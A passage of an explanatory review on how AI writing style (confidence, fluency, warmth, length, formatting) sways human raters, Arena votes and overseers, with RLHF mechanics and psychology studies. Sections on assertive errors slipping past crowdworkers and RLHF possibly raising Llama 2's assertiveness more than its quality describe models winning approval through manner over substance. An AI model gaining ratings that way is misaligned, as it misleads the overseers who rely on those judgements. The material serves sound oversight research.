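# How AI interaction style affects the independence of human evaluators and overseers

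## What does it mean to judge an AI independently?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on people to compare a chatbot's answers during training, decide whether a system is safe enough to release, rate it once the public can use it, and approve or refuse the actions it proposes. These people know the system mainly through its outputs, which differ in manner as well as content. An output may be fluent or clumsy, confident or hedged, long or short, friendly or curt. Here, a person judges independently to the degree that their verdict depends on the output's content and not on its manner. Developers train later models on these verdicts, and other people use them to decide how far to trust a system, so a judgement that favours a pleasing manner can have effects well beyond the person who made it.

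### Who does the judging

Much of the judgement that goes into training comes from paid raters, who score or compare AI outputs, usually on contract to a data company that sells the results to AI developers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes doctors, lawyers and engineers who teach and grade models. One data company, Mercor, says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article follows a worker who graded chatbot conversations on instruction-following and suitable tone, so raters are sometimes explicitly asked to judge a chatbot's manner. Their working conditions can make careful reading difficult. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems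 data workers face in the United States.

Other judges are volunteers. On the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or for a tie. Ordinary users also judge answers, often without thinking of themselves as evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on that training method, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and chat products that show two replies and ask which is better. Companies can also infer approval from behaviour, such as how long someone stays on a page or whether they repeat a question.

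Overseers, by contrast, monitor, approve, correct or stop a system. The need for oversight is clearest with AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves through other software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI in software security, separates three roles that discussions of "human oversight" tend to merge. An operator approves individual actions. A supervisor sets limits in advance, watches the system work within them and can halt it. An accountable owner decides what the system is for, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the outcome. Ghanem adds that having an operator without the competence, information and time to decide should not count as oversight.

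Outside evaluators test a model but don't work for the company that built it. Officials write the rules or approve particular uses, often relying on other people's tests. According to Ghanem's summary, the European Union's AI Act already requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestions.

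### Style and substance

Substance is an answer's content and whether it is correct, complete and safe. Style is how the answer presents that content, through its tone, confidence, length, formatting, warmth and ease of reading. Lambert gives the example of two replies that offer nearly the same advice in different styles to a user who panics about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply first acknowledges the stress and then recommends a practice run and some rest.

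Writing can be fluent without being accurate. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) includes a scoring guide for fluency under which a factually wrong sentence can still count as fluent if it reads smoothly. But Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that people take ease of reading as a sign of truth and usefulness, and that any evaluation of language models must at least separate style from substance.

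Judging an answer independently of its style is hard because style can be a real merit. Numbered steps help someone repairing a boiler more than a dense paragraph does, and a warning at the top of an answer protects more readers than the same warning at the bottom. Lambert objects to critics who dismiss preference training as "just style transfer", and argues that style is closely tied to the information itself. In one example from his book, an early model answers a question about how to sleep better with three tips in one sentence, while a later model uses headings, bullets and bold type. The later answer also mentions morning light and suggests seeing a clinician if the problem persists. A rater who prefers it may like the layout, the extra advice or both, and the recorded choice doesn't show which.

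Confidence is the hardest case. It is a matter of style only if readers draw the same conclusion about the strength of the evidence whichever version they read. In an experiment for *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), 129 people compared scientific findings written by humans with AI rewrites of them and marked which version sounded more confident. The experiment treats the two versions as the same claim in different styles. But saying that a drug *does* reduce pain is a stronger claim than saying that it *may*, and a reader who acts on the stronger claim is relying on something the evidence did not support.

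Whether a rater's preference for a style counts as an error also depends on why the designers consulted the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three purposes. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, and then a preference for warm prose is a mistake if the designers do not share it. Raters may instead provide evidence. Any influence of style is then an error if the question is whether an answer is true, but if the question is what the community likes, that preference is part of what is being studied. Or raters may have authority, as a representative sample of the public entitled to decide how a system should behave, in which case they can choose warmth. A single question such as "which answer is better?" mixes these purposes. Coyne recommends that designers split the rater's task into separate dimensions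 and decide the purpose of each.

### From a choice to a trained model

Most preference data begins with a question like that. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the answers to train the model, and its standard form has the following steps.

1. A model produces two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a rater picks one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form one record of preference data.
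2. If several raters judged the same pair, the developer may combine their choices, for instance by majority.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward.
4. The first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

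The third step usually rests on a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, and r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. The sigmoid is the function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Training uses raters' choices to adjust the reward model until the answers they chose tend to score above the ones they rejected.

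The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave every prediction unchanged. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a reward as an absolute measure of quality. The record also doesn't include the rater's reason. Suppose that raters see many pairs of equally correct answers, one plain and one polished, and choose the polished one 65% of the time. The formula then fits best when polish adds about 0.62 units of reward, because sigmoid(0.62) is roughly 0.65. The reward model cannot mark those units as a matter of taste. They add to the score just as units earned by accuracy do, and the fourth step trains the AI to earn both.

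Lambert points out that the answer a rater chooses is only better than the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer. The choice of pairs also matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, a model trained on the data may learn preferences about format but not subtle truthfulness.

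Not all training works this way. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains on the chosen and rejected answers themselves, so the raters' tastes affect the model more directly. In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is right without a human opinion. Other AI models now make many of the comparisons, largely because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI comparison less than a cent. Human taste matters most when software can't check the answer and the developer wants to know what people think.

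### Measuring independence

Experimenters can measure independence of judgement. They start with a set of answers whose correctness is already known, prepare two versions of each that make the same claims in different styles, and randomly assign raters to one version or the other. The raters judge whether the answer is correct, and the experimenters measure how much the verdicts differ between versions. Since both versions are equally correct, any systematic difference comes from style.

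Suppose a rater accepts 40% of wrong answers as right when they are written in a plain style, and 60% of equally wrong answers when they are written in a polished style. Style alone has then raised the rater's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted as right, by 20 percentage points.

A rater can show little or no gap between styles and still judge badly. Someone who tosses a coin accepts half of all answers, whatever their style. The experiment must therefore include correct answers as well as wrong ones and check that raters accept more of the correct ones. Including correct answers also reveals the opposite error, where a rater rejects a correct answer because it looks plain.

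*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a design of this sort, but with AI models as judges instead of people. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in a more formal and authoritative tone, without changing any facts and keeping the length within 20% of the original. In a separate version, it padded only the flawed answer to about twice its length. The weak point of any such design is the rewriting, which may change the substance as well as the style. For *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), another study of AI judges, people inspected 320 pairs of original and restyled research ideas and found the scientific substance intact in 93.1% of them. That is a good result, but a changed verdict might have been justified in the other 22 or so pairs, which is enough to matter if the measured effect of style is small. Researchers who have only existing votes to work with cannot rewrite the answers, so they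 estimate the influence of style statistically, using a method called style control.

The result of such a test depends on both the person and the model. A chemist may catch a polished error in chemistry but miss one in contract law, and a reader who distrusts one model's breezy tone may trust another's sober one. Ghanem therefore defines independence by a ratio, the rate at which a reviewer misses a particular model's flaws divided by the rate at which the same reviewer misses flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 means that the reviewer and the model fail independently, and a higher ratio means that the reviewer is worse at catching that model's flaws than unrelated ones. In the toy example, if the model always writes polished prose and the unrelated errors are plainly written, the rater's ratio is 60 / 40, or 1.5.

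Ghanem also argues that a person's independence from a machine declines with exposure. A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view may adopt its assumptions, and one who watches a system that is nearly always right may stop checking. Ghanem partly relies on an experiment by Perry and colleagues, in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. That experiment compared people with and without an assistant but did not track anyone's judgement over time, so Ghanem lists the effect of seeing the verdict first as a hypothesis still to be tested.

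Auditors usually mean something different by independence. Under the engineering standard IEEE 1012, it depends on whether the checker is separate from the developer technically, managerially and financially, which is largely about who employs and pays whom. Such separation guards against pressure to give a convenient verdict, and Ghanem would keep it for human reviewers, but it doesn't address the influence of style. An evaluator with no financial tie to a company can still be won over by a well-written answer, while an employee who judges unlabelled answers against a reference solution may hardly notice how they are written.

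### Why more raters may not help

The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to combine the verdicts of several. This works well against random errors, such as a lapse of attention or a misplaced click, because one rater's mistake seldom coincides with another's. It works less well when the raters share a bias towards polished answers.

Suppose three raters like the one in the toy example judge each wrong answer by majority vote, and their errors are otherwise independent. If each rater accepts a wrong answer with probability p, the panel accepts it when all three or exactly two of them do, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The panel therefore accepts 35.2% of wrong answers when they are plain (p = 0.4) and 64.8% when they are polished (p = 0.6). With eleven raters, the gap between the two rates is wider.

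| Raters voting | Wrong answers accepted, plain style | Wrong answers accepted, polished style | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | 35.2% | 64.8% | 29.6 |
| 11 | 24.7% | 75.3% | 50.7 |

The panel gets better at rejecting plainly written errors but worse at rejecting polished ones, because majority voting amplifies whichever verdict is already more likely, and polish has made the typical rater more likely than not to accept a wrong answer. Averaging the individual verdicts instead would leave the gap at 20 points and only measure it more precisely. If polish raised the rate of accepting wrong answers only from 20% to 40%, a large enough panel voting by majority would reject nearly every wrong answer in either style.

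Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI-generated preference data is the reverse. "Low" is best read as a comparison with AI judges, because the same book lists long answers, formatting habits and agreement with the user among the biases that enter preference data. Pooling would fix most of the problems with human raters only if the rule held without qualification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that pooling comparisons from many evaluators produces a score that depends on whose choices the developer sampled and how the method combined them, not a neutral human preference.

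The assumption that errors are otherwise independent is also optimistic. Raters who share a training course, a set of instructions or a gap in their knowledge tend to miss the same things for reasons unrelated to style. Software engineers have measured how much shared errors can reduce reliability. In a study by Nogueira and colleagues that Ghanem cites, a majority vote among five programs written by different AI models achieved less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have allowed.

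## Why do errors slip past people when text is fluent and confident?

Checking a claim takes longer than reading it. A rater who wants to know whether a summary has a date wrong must go back to the original article, but can judge the summary's tone and grammar within a sentence or two. Raters in a hurry therefore have a reason to judge an answer's accuracy by how it sounds. This shortcut is reasonable with people, because those who write clearly and speak with confidence often know their subject, but a language model can write false sentences as smoothly as true ones.

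Psychologists described several forms of this shortcut long before chatbots existed, mostly in experiments with printed statements, human advisers and desktop computers. Some of the best-known results did not replicate, and researchers have directly tested only some of the ideas on text from language models.

### Ease of reading

According to the theory of processing fluency, people notice that a statement feels easy to take in, don't know why, and treat the ease as a sign that the statement is true. Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by changing only the colour of the print. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which stand out, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which stand out less. The students judged the fainter statements true at about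 chance level, and the clearer ones more often. The difference was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has an effect nearly four times as large.

Even the small effect of colour is now in doubt. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies modelled on a later experiment of the same kind. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which confirmed that these were easier to process, but did not judge them true more often. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had assumed.

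*Reversing the Truth Effect* offers an explanation that would allow for such variation: people learn to trust fluency because statements that are easy to process tend to be true in everyday life. In one of its three experiments, the usual effect reversed after training changed the relationship between ease and truth. In another, participants who had learned from coloured print that easy statements were false applied this to repeated statements as well. If this explanation is right, readers of AI text are relying on a relationship they learned from human writers. They could in principle unlearn it, but only if they found out which fluent answers were wrong.

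Psychologists also inferred that hard-to-read text should make people think harder. In 2007 Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre gave 40 Princeton students three maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Students solved an average of 1.90 puzzles when they read them in a clear font and 2.45 when they read them in a poor one. The result became famous, partly through Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled it with 16 attempts to repeat it, covering more than 7,300 people in total. The averages were 1.43 with the clear font and 1.42 with the poor one, and none of the 16 repeat studies found a significant benefit from the poor font.

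Meyer and colleagues also found a probable explanation for the original result. Nearly all of the difference between the fonts came from a single puzzle: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? (The answer is 5 minutes.) Sixteen of the 20 students with the poor font solved it, but only 4 of the 20 with the clear font did. Half of another 300 Princeton students solved it, so the clear-font group seems to have been unusually weak on it by chance. The poor font slowed people down slightly, from about 50 seconds to 53, without improving their answers. It also made no difference among people with high scores on intelligence tests. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, later found no benefit for people at any level of numeracy.

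Making AI output unpleasant to read is therefore unlikely to make people better judges of it, although other kinds of deliberate friction may work differently. The failure of the font experiments doesn't refute the separate idea that easy text seems truer, since people could trust easy text more without reasoning any better about hard text. But there is also little direct evidence for that idea with AI. Coloured print is very different from well-written prose, and when Elangovan and colleagues warn that raters confuse fluent writing with truth, they infer this from the older psychology research and report no experiment of their own.

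### Confidence

*The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) describes the confidence heuristic in two parts: knowing the right answer makes a person confident, and a confident person persuades others. Following a confident adviser is sensible as long as the adviser's confidence comes from knowing the right answer.

Paul Price and Eric Stone showed that people tend to prefer confident advisers even when the confidence is unwarranted. In three experiments for *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), they asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated how likely several stocks were to rise. One adviser's estimates were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events the adviser called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The other's estimates were too extreme, yet the students tended to prefer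 that adviser and think them more knowledgeable. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the work, Stone says that people credit the more confident adviser with more correct judgements even when that adviser hasn't made more.

Whether an adviser's confidence backfires depends on whether people learn the correct answers. In *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), 184 people guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with help from an adviser. Some advisers were about 95% confident on average and others about 30%, and within each group some were right about the first five photographs and others wrong. Participants saw the true weight after each of those five, and they rated the confident but wrong advisers low on credibility. In a second study, participants either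 received no feedback or had to pay for it, and confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident the adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying the record of the adviser's performance.

Most people who rate AI answers are in the second group's position. A rater who approves a wrong answer about tax law usually moves on to the next task and never learns of the mistake, and checking the answer takes time that the rater may not have. If people treat models as they treat human advisers, a confident tone would make a wrong answer more credible and also make the rater less inclined to check it.

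The heuristic has exceptions. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective people regard a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one. Advisers can also seem more expert if they lower their average confidence but vary it more from one prediction to the next. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave participants an adviser's best guess about quantities such as future deaths from COVID-19, sometimes with a range around it. In all but one of their studies, participants were at least somewhat more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with a range. So stating uncertainty in numbers need not make advice less persuasive. But the pattern did not depend on how good the advice was, which suggests that a well-presented range can persuade people much as a confident tone does.

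### Assertive errors in AI text

People's general impression of something can also affect how they judge its particular qualities, which psychologists call the halo effect. In a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, students watched an interview with a college instructor with a European accent. Those who saw him behave warmly found his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw him behave coldly found the same features irritating. Elangovan and colleagues suspect that a well-written answer benefits in the same way, and that rating scales are especially prone to this effect because they record impressions. In 9 of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals, researchers used such scales to measure whether a model's answers were correct and complete.

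*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early controlled test on language models that covers both the halo effect and confidence. It began with 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance and refusal to answer. A separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though the first group had been able to spot them.

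In some prompt-output pairs, Hosking and colleagues replaced the output with one the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these outputs as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a text less accurate or consistent. Hosking and colleagues think that crowdworkers form an early opinion of a response and let it influence their verdict on each type of error. This fits the halo effect, but some crowdworkers may have misunderstood the question and marked an off-topic answer as "incorrect".

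The second part of the study varied tone. Five models answered the same kinds of prompts, either normally or with an extra instruction hidden from the crowdworkers. The instruction told the model to write assertively, as if it knew the subject well; hesitantly, as if it didn't; in complex language; or in simple language. The crowdworkers produced 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs, including quality checks. Tone might also affect how many mistakes a model makes, so the three researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error and used their verdicts as an estimate of the truth.

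The hesitant instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so the main results exclude refusals. The results for factual errors were as follows.

| Hidden instruction | Outputs crowdworkers marked as wrong | Outputs the researchers marked as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

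Crowdworkers missed many errors at every tone. As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors, but crowdworkers marked fewer. The crowdworkers' figure was more than half of the researchers' figure for hesitant text and about a tenth of it for assertive text. Inconsistencies with the prompt followed a similar pattern. Crowdworkers marked them in 8.5% of hesitant outputs and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers marked them in 14.6% and 19.3%.

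In the rows for simple and complex language, crowdworkers found about as many errors in the simple outputs as in the complex ones. If ease of reading made text seem true, they should have found fewer in the simple outputs. This is evidence against a strong effect of processing fluency on these raters, although complex vocabulary may also have made the writer seem expert, which would have offset the effect of being harder to read.

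The experiment has several weaknesses. The models wrote new text for each instruction instead of restating the same claims in a different tone. Hesitant outputs tended to be shorter and assert fewer facts, so their errors may have been different and easier to notice. The percentages also rest on small numbers. If the researchers split their 300 examples evenly among the five rows, each row has about 60, so 24.6% is about 15 errors and 12.5% is 7 or 8. Finally, the researchers who served as the experts knew the hypothesis and could hardly have missed the tone of what they were reading, so they might have searched assertive text harder because they expected it to hide errors.

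The crowdworkers also had little time. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of outputs, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies they spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but few people could verify a whole how-to guide that quickly. Hosking and colleagues also combined the verdicts on each output by taking the most common one, so a mistake that only one annotator in four noticed would not be counted. The short time and the way verdicts were combined would both lower the crowd's error figures whatever the tone of the text. They don't explain why the shortfall was so much larger for assertive text, but better-paid raters with more time might show a smaller effect.

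Another group of crowdworkers rated how assertive each output was, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This correlation doesn't show which rating influenced the other. Raters may give higher scores to assertive answers, or good answers may strike people as more assertive. The second explanation is made more likely by the question's wording, since raters were asked how "assertive and persuasive" the response was, and an answer can be persuasive because it is good. The hidden instructions are better evidence of direction because they changed the tone before anyone rated the text. Assertive outputs scored slightly higher than normal ones and hesitant outputs scored lowest, but the instructions had also changed the content.

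Hosking and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They suggest that its RLHF training may have raised its assertiveness more than its quality, but they call the evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways. Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive for the same quality, so a model can apparently score well without sounding so confident.

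### Telling right answers from wrong ones

If unwarranted confident wording misleads people, then wording that matches the model's real chance of being right should help them. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. The probability of its chosen answer gives some indication of whether it is right, because it tends to be higher when the answer is correct. Users normally see only the text, not these probabilities.

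Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's information about whether its answer is right reaches the reader. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered difficult multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time.

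Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This result calls for caution because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 55% of the selected questions correctly, and participants had no reason to expect such a hard set. The choice of questions less easily explains why participants had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

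A second experiment had the models declare themselves sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of the probability they actually assigned to the answer, and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with about nine for bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Participants' confidence closely followed the declared confidence. It also rose with length, but longer explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. They did so 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with bare statements, a difference too small to show that length affected their judgment either way.

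Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the stated confidence matched the model's real probability. In this subset, participants' estimates were closer to the models' true accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than if they had kept the model's. Accurate hedging would be more useful to an overseer who can reject an answer or send it to a specialist than to a user who must choose one.

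Even when a model hedges honestly, a reader who understood every hedge perfectly would still accept some confident mistakes. The models in that study are now old, but *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews more recent measurements and finds that models' confidence signals still separate right from wrong factual answers only about 70% to 85% of the time. In its worked example, reducing a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means also withholding more than half of its correct ones.

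How people interpret a hedge can depend on what else the speaker has said. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I*, had people play a trivia game with AI agents, with 50 participants in each of three experiments. Participants saw a question and the opening of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They won a point if they relied on the agent and it was right, lost one if it was wrong, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up later. In one of the experiments, participants relied on about 95% of the highly confident replies and 10% of the unconfident ones. They relied on moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", about five percentage points more often when the agent was usually unsure than when it was usually certain.

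Participants also relied on moderately confident replies more often in mathematics (58.5% of the time) than in law (49.6%), perhaps because they think of computers as good at calculation. The game hid the answers, so participants had little but the wording to go on, and the experiment can't show how many errors they would have missed had they seen the full text. It does show that developers can't expect a phrase like "I think" to convey the same degree of doubt everywhere.

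### Warmth and politeness

The remaining explanation is politeness. Social response theory holds that people apply social rules to machines that show human-like cues, even when they know they are dealing with a machine. In a well-known experiment from the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave kinder ratings when the same computer asked for them than when they answered elsewhere. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the study in 2023 and found that people no longer treat desktop computers this way. She suggested that the theory may apply only to technology that is still new. Chatbots are newer and far more human-like than desktops, so the original result may fit them better, but this has to be tested separately.

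In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues compared two agents that gave equivalent replies, except that one began half of them with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" Participants rated replies with a greeting 33% higher for warmth and 8% higher for competence, but their reliance rose by only 1.7%. The paper's abstract reports that people rely 30% more on models they perceive as more competent, but this figure compares participants who had formed different opinions of the agent. Those opinions were not randomly assigned, so the figure does not measure the effect of a greeting or any other feature of style. In this game, politeness affected people's feelings about the agent far more than their behaviour, which changed a great deal with the agent's stated confidence.

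*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) tested friendliness in a full conversation with a newer model, GPT-4.1. The 470 participants had eight minutes to find an embassy on a city map. Some asked a friendly chatbot for directions, some asked a curt one, and a control group clicked through written instructions. Both chatbots described the same route. Participants were more satisfied with the friendly chatbot, which scored about 102 on a scale from 19 to 133, against 96 for the curt one. With the friendly chatbot, 76% of participants found the embassy, against 62% with the curt one. The control group found it most often. The friendly tone had no significant effect on how natural or helpful participants found the chatbot, or on whether they would rather have asked a human.

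The friendly chatbot came with better results in this experiment, so a warm manner does not always distract from substance. Tone may not fully explain the difference, because the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks. The experiment also does not show whether friendliness helps errors slip past people, since both chatbots followed a correct route and participants had no planted mistakes to catch.

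Satisfaction can be a poor guide to whether people got the right answer. In one study, participants had to find an embassy and never learned whether they had picked the right building. Those who picked correctly were not significantly more satisfied with the conversation than those who didn't. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than other participants but less likely to find the embassy.

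## How far do formatting and length decide votes between models?

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers judged texts that researchers had chosen. Arenas collect votes on a far larger scale, from people who ask their own questions. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people now use Arena's scores to evaluate billions of dollars of investment. The influence of style on these votes is hard to isolate because models that format their answers differently usually also differ in accuracy and completeness.

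### How style control works

Arena's users can vote for either answer, a tie, or "both are bad", and they see the models' names only after voting. Analysts then fit the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, estimating one strength for each model instead of a reward for each answer. On Arena's published scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, and a 100-point gap means the stronger model should win about 64% of the time.

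The plain formula has no term for style, so if voters like long answers, a model that writes long answers looks strong. In August 2024 the research group that ran the site at the time introduced a correction, style control. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* sets out the method, which adds the differences in style between the two answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β_A − β_B + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + … + γ_k z_k)

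Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one style feature, and its coefficient γ measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The fit estimates the strengths and coefficients together, and can separate them partly because the length of a model's answers varies from one question to the next. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, this raises the length coefficient instead of the model's strength.

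LMSYS measured each answer's length in tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) and counted its headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. It then rescaled the results so that each coefficient corresponds to a difference of one standard deviation, roughly a typical gap between two answers.

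### Length and tone in Arena's votes

Length had a coefficient of 0.249. Between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer has about a 56% chance of winning (sigmoid(0.249) ≈ 0.56). The coefficients for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold (0.019) correspond to chances below 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Formatted answers tend to be long, so formatting looks more important when the formula omits length.

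Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the formula. A Google model sorted the chatbot's side of each conversation into five tones. Length again had by far the largest coefficient.

| Feature | Coefficient |
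|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.029 |
| Lists | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.014 |
| Emoji | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | −0.003 |

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure isn't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Chen, Chiang and colleagues think this reflects users who ask a chatbot to "roast" them. Those users asked for a harsh tone, so it would be odd to treat their votes as mistakes.

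*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's ranking has applied style control by default since May 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 Arena stopped applying it to the ranking of models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct for two other biases it had found in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

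### The same four features in a smaller arena

Huang and colleagues also ran their own arena. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and visitors at a conference and online voted between the chatbots' answers. Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting. Huang and colleagues calculated the style coefficients the same way LMSYS did.

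| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The RSI Arena figures are rough because they come from only 795 votes in the first round and 1,096 in the second. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.04 to 0.37, which includes both zero and Arena's value. The clearest difference is for lists, where the intervals in both rounds lie entirely above Arena's 0.031. Even this comparison is inexact, because a standard deviation represents a different amount of formatting in each arena. Still, nothing in the table suggests that lists influence voters equally everywhere.

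The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. The share rose from 57% when the two answers were similar in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. Some of the longer answers were surely better, because several chatbots often gave very short replies. The lowest-rated chatbot, trained by an agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, wrote fewer than 150 characters in about a fifth of its answers.

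After seeing its votes, that agent lengthened its chatbot's median answer from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, the chatbot went from trailing a fixed reference model by 207 points to trailing it by 35. Either the longer answers were more complete, or style control did not fully remove the effect of voters' preference for length. But another chatbot gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

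### 137,293 votes in French

The most detailed analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses data from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It ranks 116 models from 137,293 French-language votes in which the user preferred one answer to the other. Users sometimes keep chatting after they vote, so the researchers reconstructed each answer as it stood at the time of the vote.

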